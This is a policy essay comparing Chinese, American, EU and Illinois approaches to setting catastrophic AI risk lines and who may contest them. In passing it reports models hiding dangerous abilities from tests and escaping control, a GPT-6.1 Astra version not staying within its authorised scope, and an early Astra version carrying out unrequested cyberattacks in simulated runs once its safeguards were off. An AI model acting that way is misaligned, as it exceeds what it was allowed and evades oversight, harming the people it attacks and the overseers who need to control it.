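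The record on accountability is mixed. The ministries published numerical thresholds and invited public comments. The ministry says they had already consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies, but it doesn't mention any consultation with foreign users. The Chinese exporter applies for the licence, so a Kenyan hospital would depend on its supplier to challenge a refusal. Outside tests of open-weight models help foreigners more than anything in the procedure does.

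### A say for everyone affected

Buchanan and Keohane's account relies mainly on states. A more radical democratic idea, the all-affected principle, holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Dahl argued that, despite its difficulties, it was probably the best general principle available for deciding whom to include.

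The principle is hard to apply partly because a decision affects different people depending on its outcome. China's decision on a model would affect foreign hospitals that wanted it if the model were banned, and people it might harm if it were allowed. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle must therefore include everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. Followed consistently, it would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

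Another objection is that people affected by a decision sometimes have no claim to a say in it. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, four men propose to the same woman. Her choice will matter greatly to each of them, but none has a right to vote on it. Likewise, a Chinese company can close a product without giving its foreign customers a vote, even if the closure disappoints them.

Both objections are weaker if the principle covers only serious harm that people have not accepted. The woman's decision denies the men something that was hers to give, whereas a person killed by a dangerous model loses something that was already theirs. On this reading, people abroad have a strong claim to a say in risk lines that may expose them to a catastrophe, but a weak claim to a say in access to Chinese products. Foreigners who must obey a standard have a claim for a different reason. Many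 philosophers think people should have a say in rules that bind them, even rules that affect them only slightly.

Countries can have a say in a decision without having a vote or a veto. Under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental assessment, a country must notify and consult its neighbours before approving projects likely to cause them significant environmental harm. It must take their comments into account, but it still makes the decision. Democracies can neglect this duty too. The treaty's compliance committee criticised Britain for failing to notify other countries about the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant.

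A similar rule for AI could require a government to notify other countries, share test results and answer objections before a developer releases a model above an agreed danger level. Consultation would have little effect on a government that ignored every objection, but it would at least give the people in danger information and time to prepare, which they now get only if a developer or regulator chooses to provide them.

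### Routes to wider consent

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The commerce ministry now promises easier exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making among the organization's members. Joining could be a good deal for a poor country and might give it some influence over Chinese rules.

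If a government consents to the rules in return for technology, its consent is weaker evidence that it accepts them, especially if it has no other supplier. The offer is also hard to reconcile with the safety reasons for the controls, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous in a member state. It would make more sense for members to accept safeguards in return for the technology. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works roughly like this, since states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and can get help with peaceful nuclear power. To meet Buchanan and Keohane's test, the organisation would also need democratic members able to reject a Chinese proposal.

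International standards are a more established route. Chinese experts can propose standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where each country has one vote. A draft normally needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. China therefore has to persuade other countries. The draft catalogue would help by giving automatic licences for exports connected with international standard-setting.

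ISO standards are voluntary, but WTO rules require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A safety test that began in a Chinese committee could therefore end up in Brazilian law. An ISO vote would give the test better support abroad than China's economic weight alone could. Still, most voters are specialists from companies and national standards bodies, who are better placed to agree on tests than on how much risk the public must accept.

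The United Nations is the most inclusive route. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance in which all governments can take part. The panel can assess the evidence but not prescribe policy, so it could help countries agree on the size of a risk but would not decide how much risk to tolerate. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states on such matters. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but China and the United States can each veto them, so it would probably fail to act when the two disagreed.

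An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would have the most immediate effect, because companies in those two countries build most of the leading models. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. The Chinese government calls it the China–US AI Dialogue. A channel for incidents could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not set a risk line.

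Even a successful agreement would leave out the nearly 80 percent of people who live in neither country. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 suggests a way to reduce that problem. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, then opened the treaty to all countries, and more than 100 others joined. Most of them had no part in writing the terms, but they could at least decide whether to accept them.

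China objects that American companies' proposals for a slowdown exclude it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress, though he also called for global cooperation. The objection is weak if American companies slow down only themselves, since their restraint would make people in China safer without requiring anything of them. It is much stronger if the United States also limits sales of advanced chips to China, a policy Amodei has supported. Chinese developers would then face a limit on their progress that China had no part in setting. By the same reasoning, countries that depend on Chinese models can complain about Announcement No. 48.

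### American limits on foreign access

The United States has tried similar controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the figure that now appears in the Chinese draft. Companies based in the United States and 18 favoured countries faced looser requirements. The 18 did not include Switzerland, Poland or Portugal, although all three are democracies and the last two are NATO allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

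In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign users from two AI models, according to the Shenzhen trade bulletin. By early July the department had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's main models, which appears to have been the same measure. Such a ban is harsher on ordinary foreign customers than the Chinese draft, which does not restrict remote access. It would also be more effective, because the leading American models are closed, so users abroad cannot keep a copy.

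American officials answer to an elected president and Congress, so their limits have a domestic basis that Chinese limits lack. But Swiss and Kenyan citizens do not vote in American elections, so under the all-affected principle those elections cannot settle how much danger people abroad must bear. The democracies outside the favoured group did not consent to the 2025 rule either. If the purpose was to withhold American technology, the United States did not need their consent, just as China does not need other countries' consent to withhold its own.

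The benefit of an access ban depends on the alternatives. A ban on foreign use could keep a powerful hacking model from some attackers, but it would also stop foreign companies from using the model to repair their software, and it wouldn't affect attackers inside the United States. Checking customers' identities and restricting only the dangerous functions might prevent more harm with fewer drawbacks. The June order lasted only a few weeks, which could mean that officials corrected a mistake or that companies lobbied successfully.

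American courts can offer foreign users accountability that Chinese courts cannot, but they offer less than usual on export controls because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review. A Swiss hospital that lost access to an American model could ask its own government to complain, or look for another supplier. It would have much the same options if China refused a licence.

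## Do elected governments and private developers have a stronger claim?

Elected governments have a stronger claim than the Chinese party-state to decide how much catastrophic risk their own citizens must accept, because those citizens can contest the rules and replace the politicians who made them. So far, however, laws in Europe and the United States require certain developers to manage catastrophic risk but mostly let those developers decide how much is too much. Developers know their models best, but they judge themselves and can rewrite their own rules.

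### Why democracies delegate to experts

Americans never voted on how safe a nuclear reactor must be. In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public, and it later left the details to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. In 1986 the NRC set a goal for people living near a reactor. Their risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. Accidents killed about 5 Americans in 10,000 each year, so the goal came to

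*0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5/10,000,000*,

or five in ten million a year. This is a choice of the tolerated risk, *T*, and unelected officials made it. A defender of Chinese risk lines can fairly ask why TC260's experts may not do the same.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone gave the standard defence of such bodies in *Regulating Europe* (1996) and later work. He argued that politicians lack technical knowledge and struggle to keep long-term promises. A minister who has promised strict reactor safety may relax the rules before an election if electricity prices rise, while a regulator with a fixed term has less reason to do so.

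Research on voters supports this worry. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A limit on catastrophic AI risk is a form of preparedness, so elected politicians may well neglect it.

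Majone thought delegation suited policies that could make nearly everyone better off, while policies that take from some people to benefit others needed a majority's approval. He also expected a regulator to work under a statute, give reasons and answer to courts. An AI risk line fits his argument only partly, because choosing *T* decides who bears a danger and who gains from accepting it.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set stricter conditions in *Unelected Power* (2018). They include these:

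- The legislature can state a goal clearly enough to monitor.
- The public's preferences about that goal are reasonably settled.
- Politicians would find it hard to stick to the policy themselves.
- The regulator's tools are likely to work, and experts outside it can judge its performance.
- The regulator does not have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and loses.

The Bank of England comes close to meeting them. The government sets an inflation target of 2 percent, and a committee of nine sets interest rates to reach it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. When inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022, anyone could see that the Bank had missed its target.

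Of Tucker's conditions, a regulator of catastrophic AI risk would clearly meet only the one about politicians' promises. A few years without a catastrophe wouldn't show that the regulator was succeeding, the public has barely discussed how much risk to accept, and models can hide dangerous abilities from tests. By Tucker's standard, a legislature could ask such a regulator to estimate risks but should choose *T* itself. This counts against letting experts make that choice, whether in Brussels, Washington or Beijing.

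### What delegation leaves to the public

In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that let it weigh costs before requiring safety improvements at existing reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, sued. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down the rule because it could let the NRC consider costs even when deciding what adequate protection required, which the statute did not allow. The NRC issued a corrected rule the next year.

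The case depended on a law that limited the agency, a published rule with stated reasons, and a court that could cancel the rule for everyone. A Chinese AI company can challenge only a particular penalty. Also, the NRC was sued by critics speaking for those who would suffer in an accident, not by the companies it regulated.

Journalists can put pressure on a regulator even when no one has broken the law. In 2011 the Associated Press reported that the NRC had repeatedly loosened standards to keep ageing reactors within the rules. The NRC disputed the report but could not block its publication. Voters can also replace the president who appoints the commissioners and the members of Congress who wrote their mandate. Hardly anyone votes on reactor safety alone, so this control is crude, but it gives politicians a reason to listen when critics find a fault.

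Elected governments sometimes weaken these protections. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner without giving a cause. A year later he ordered a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced AI models before release, and the government kept the scheme's framework confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked him to publish it. Until he does, Americans cannot judge the criteria any better than Chinese citizens can judge TC260's unpublished choice of *T*.

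### The European Union's compute threshold

The European Parliament and the member governments wrote a threshold into the EU's AI Act in 2024. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the figure is meant to capture the most advanced models, which then cost tens of millions of euros to train. The reason for the number is therefore public, but it concerns the models' size rather than a measured danger.

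A model that crosses the threshold can still go on sale. Its developer has to test it, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Many developers follow a voluntary code of practice, under which they set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise not to proceed if a model fails them. The EU has decided which developers must have a risk line but left much of the choice of *T* to them.

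Developers can contest their classification under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. A company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model itself, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. A company that loses can argue in the EU's courts that the rule behind the decision is unlawful. Ordinary citizens find it much harder to get a hearing in those courts.

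The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

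The Commission first used its powers late that month, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about training data and copyright. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can test a model itself.

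The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and Parliament or the member governments can block a change. Legislators can also amend the Act, and in July 2026 they postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, partly because technical standards were late. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators added new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools at the same time.

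Europe also relies on unelected standards committees. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the Act's legitimacy as "strained", partly because such committees turn aims like fairness into technical specifications. Rost also cites criticism that industry had better access than civil society to the drafting of the code of practice. These complaints resemble those about TC260, but in Europe an elected parliament set the aims and can take back the task of specifying them.

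### Illinois and the states

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The largest Chinese models known in October 2026 fell between the European and Illinois compute thresholds.

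Legislators also defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition exempts lawful federal government activity, so American legislators, like Chinese ones, have left part of the state outside the limit.

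From 2028, a large developer must publish the capability thresholds it uses and comply with its own framework. It may change that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Every year an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company must check whether it followed its framework. A company with very loose thresholds could still pass.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, because the law gives private citizens no right to sue. A company with $40 billion in turnover could face a fine of $1.2 billion in Europe, 400 times the highest penalty in Illinois. In Illinois, embarrassment may be a larger threat than the fine, since the company has to publish a redacted copy of the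 audit.

The legislature can amend the law, but Congress could override it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. One of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so November's election may have changed which version of the bill could pass.

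### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and the signatories say only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

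The accord contains no threshold at which a company must stop. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it also names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose who examines it and what counts as passing. Trump was elected, but his signature does not make the accord a democratic decision about *T*, because neither he nor Congress made any decision about *T*.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. A missed deadline would be easy to notice, but it carries no penalty.

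After the June order on model reviews, OpenAI's own head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", with advice from technical experts.

### Developers' own frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise. As Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

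The change is understandable because a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. It is also a clear example of the problem Majone described. A promise to pause is valuable only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic wrote the promise, judged how expensive it would be to keep, and withdrew it. Critics could object in public, but no outside body could require Anthropic to keep its promise.

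Private rules worked better in OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week halt to some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as critical, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers got access to the model's full abilities.

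These pauses delayed OpenAI and cost it money, and no public rule examined here had yet forced a comparable one. Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. But OpenAI had written the framework, classified the model and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. According to The Next Web, the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. The safety of the release therefore depended heavily on those safeguards, and the public had to trust the company that profited from the release.

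Rost rates developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" on legitimacy, accountability and whether affected people can challenge decisions. These ratings are one person's judgement, and he left out China because he could not read the Chinese rules. His reasons are still persuasive, since a company's knowledge of its models does not give anyone else a way to overrule the company.

The table compares the four sources as they stood in early December 2026.

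| Source | Who chose the line | Who can contest it | Who checks compliance | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Parliament and member governments set the compute threshold; developers set most risk criteria | Developers, before the Commission and EU courts; citizens have little access to the courts | The Commission | The Commission, subject to a veto; EU legislators |
| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature set the compute threshold; developers set capability thresholds | Developers in court; citizens by lobbying and voting | Outside auditors from 2028; the attorney general | The legislature; Congress by overriding it; developers for their own thresholds |
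| White House accord | The White House and six companies, without a numerical line | Nobody has a formal route | Company teams, auditors and board committees | The signatories |
| Developers' frameworks | Each developer | Staff and critics, informally | Mostly the developer | The developer, though Illinois will require a published reason |

### Is democratic procedure worth much without a binding line?

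Having had a vote does not help a person killed by an escaped model. Defenders of the Chinese approach can point out that democracies have spent years consulting and still let developers choose the most important thresholds. They can also cite Utah, where a state bill on advanced AI passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

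This is a serious criticism of democracies, but it does not yet favour China, which also has no binding rule that stops development at a dangerous capability. The comparison would change if China's mandatory standard on agent safety included a strict, well-tested limit while American rules stayed voluntary.

The usual answer is that rules people can contest are easier to correct. How much this matters depends on how long each system takes to act and to fix its mistakes. Let *d* be the years before a binding line exists, *q* the probability that the first line is badly wrong, and *c* the chance each year of correcting a bad one. If having no line is as dangerous as having a bad one, the expected number of badly protected years is

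*d + q/c*.

Suppose a state without elections acts at once, has a 50 percent chance of getting the line wrong and has a 5 percent chance each year of fixing a mistake. It can expect 0.5/0.05 = 10 bad years. A democracy might take four years to act and be just as likely to get the line wrong, but have a 25 percent chance each year of fixing a mistake. Counting the delay, it can expect 4 + 0.5/0.25 = 6 bad years. The first state would do better than the democracy if its yearly chance of correction were above about 8 percent. These numbers are invented, and the real dispute is about the yearly chance of correction, *c*.

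The historical evidence is mixed. China took about 35 years to abandon its one-child policy, while the NRC replaced its unlawful rule on costs within a year. But courts can also undo good limits. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but manufacturers sued and a federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991. The agency did not ban the main remaining type until 2024. The right to contest a rule helps those with the money and legal standing to use it, and for AI that will often be the developers.

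Open criticism is more clearly useful for finding mistakes than for fixing them. Outsiders can spot a bad test or a careless assumption in a published rule before anyone is hurt, which matters when waiting for results would mean waiting for a disaster. Politicians may still do nothing, but voters can then replace them. The sponsor of the Utah bill, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in June by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, though the result does not show that people voted for him because of AI.

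### People abroad have no vote in either system

The American state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The EU also sent its information requests to Chinese companies, Arab48 reports. A developer in Hangzhou may therefore have to follow EU and Illinois rules without having voted for the people who wrote them.

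That developer can stay out of those markets, but people abroad who could be harmed by a loose limit cannot avoid the danger. Elections in Illinois give them no more say over the limit than the Chinese system does.

Democracies therefore have a smaller advantage abroad than at home. A researcher in Kenya cannot vote in the EU or Illinois, but she can read the reasons for the EU's threshold and the audits that Illinois will require, and she can ask journalists or campaigners in those places to take up a fault she finds. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk also counts deaths without specifying where they must occur.
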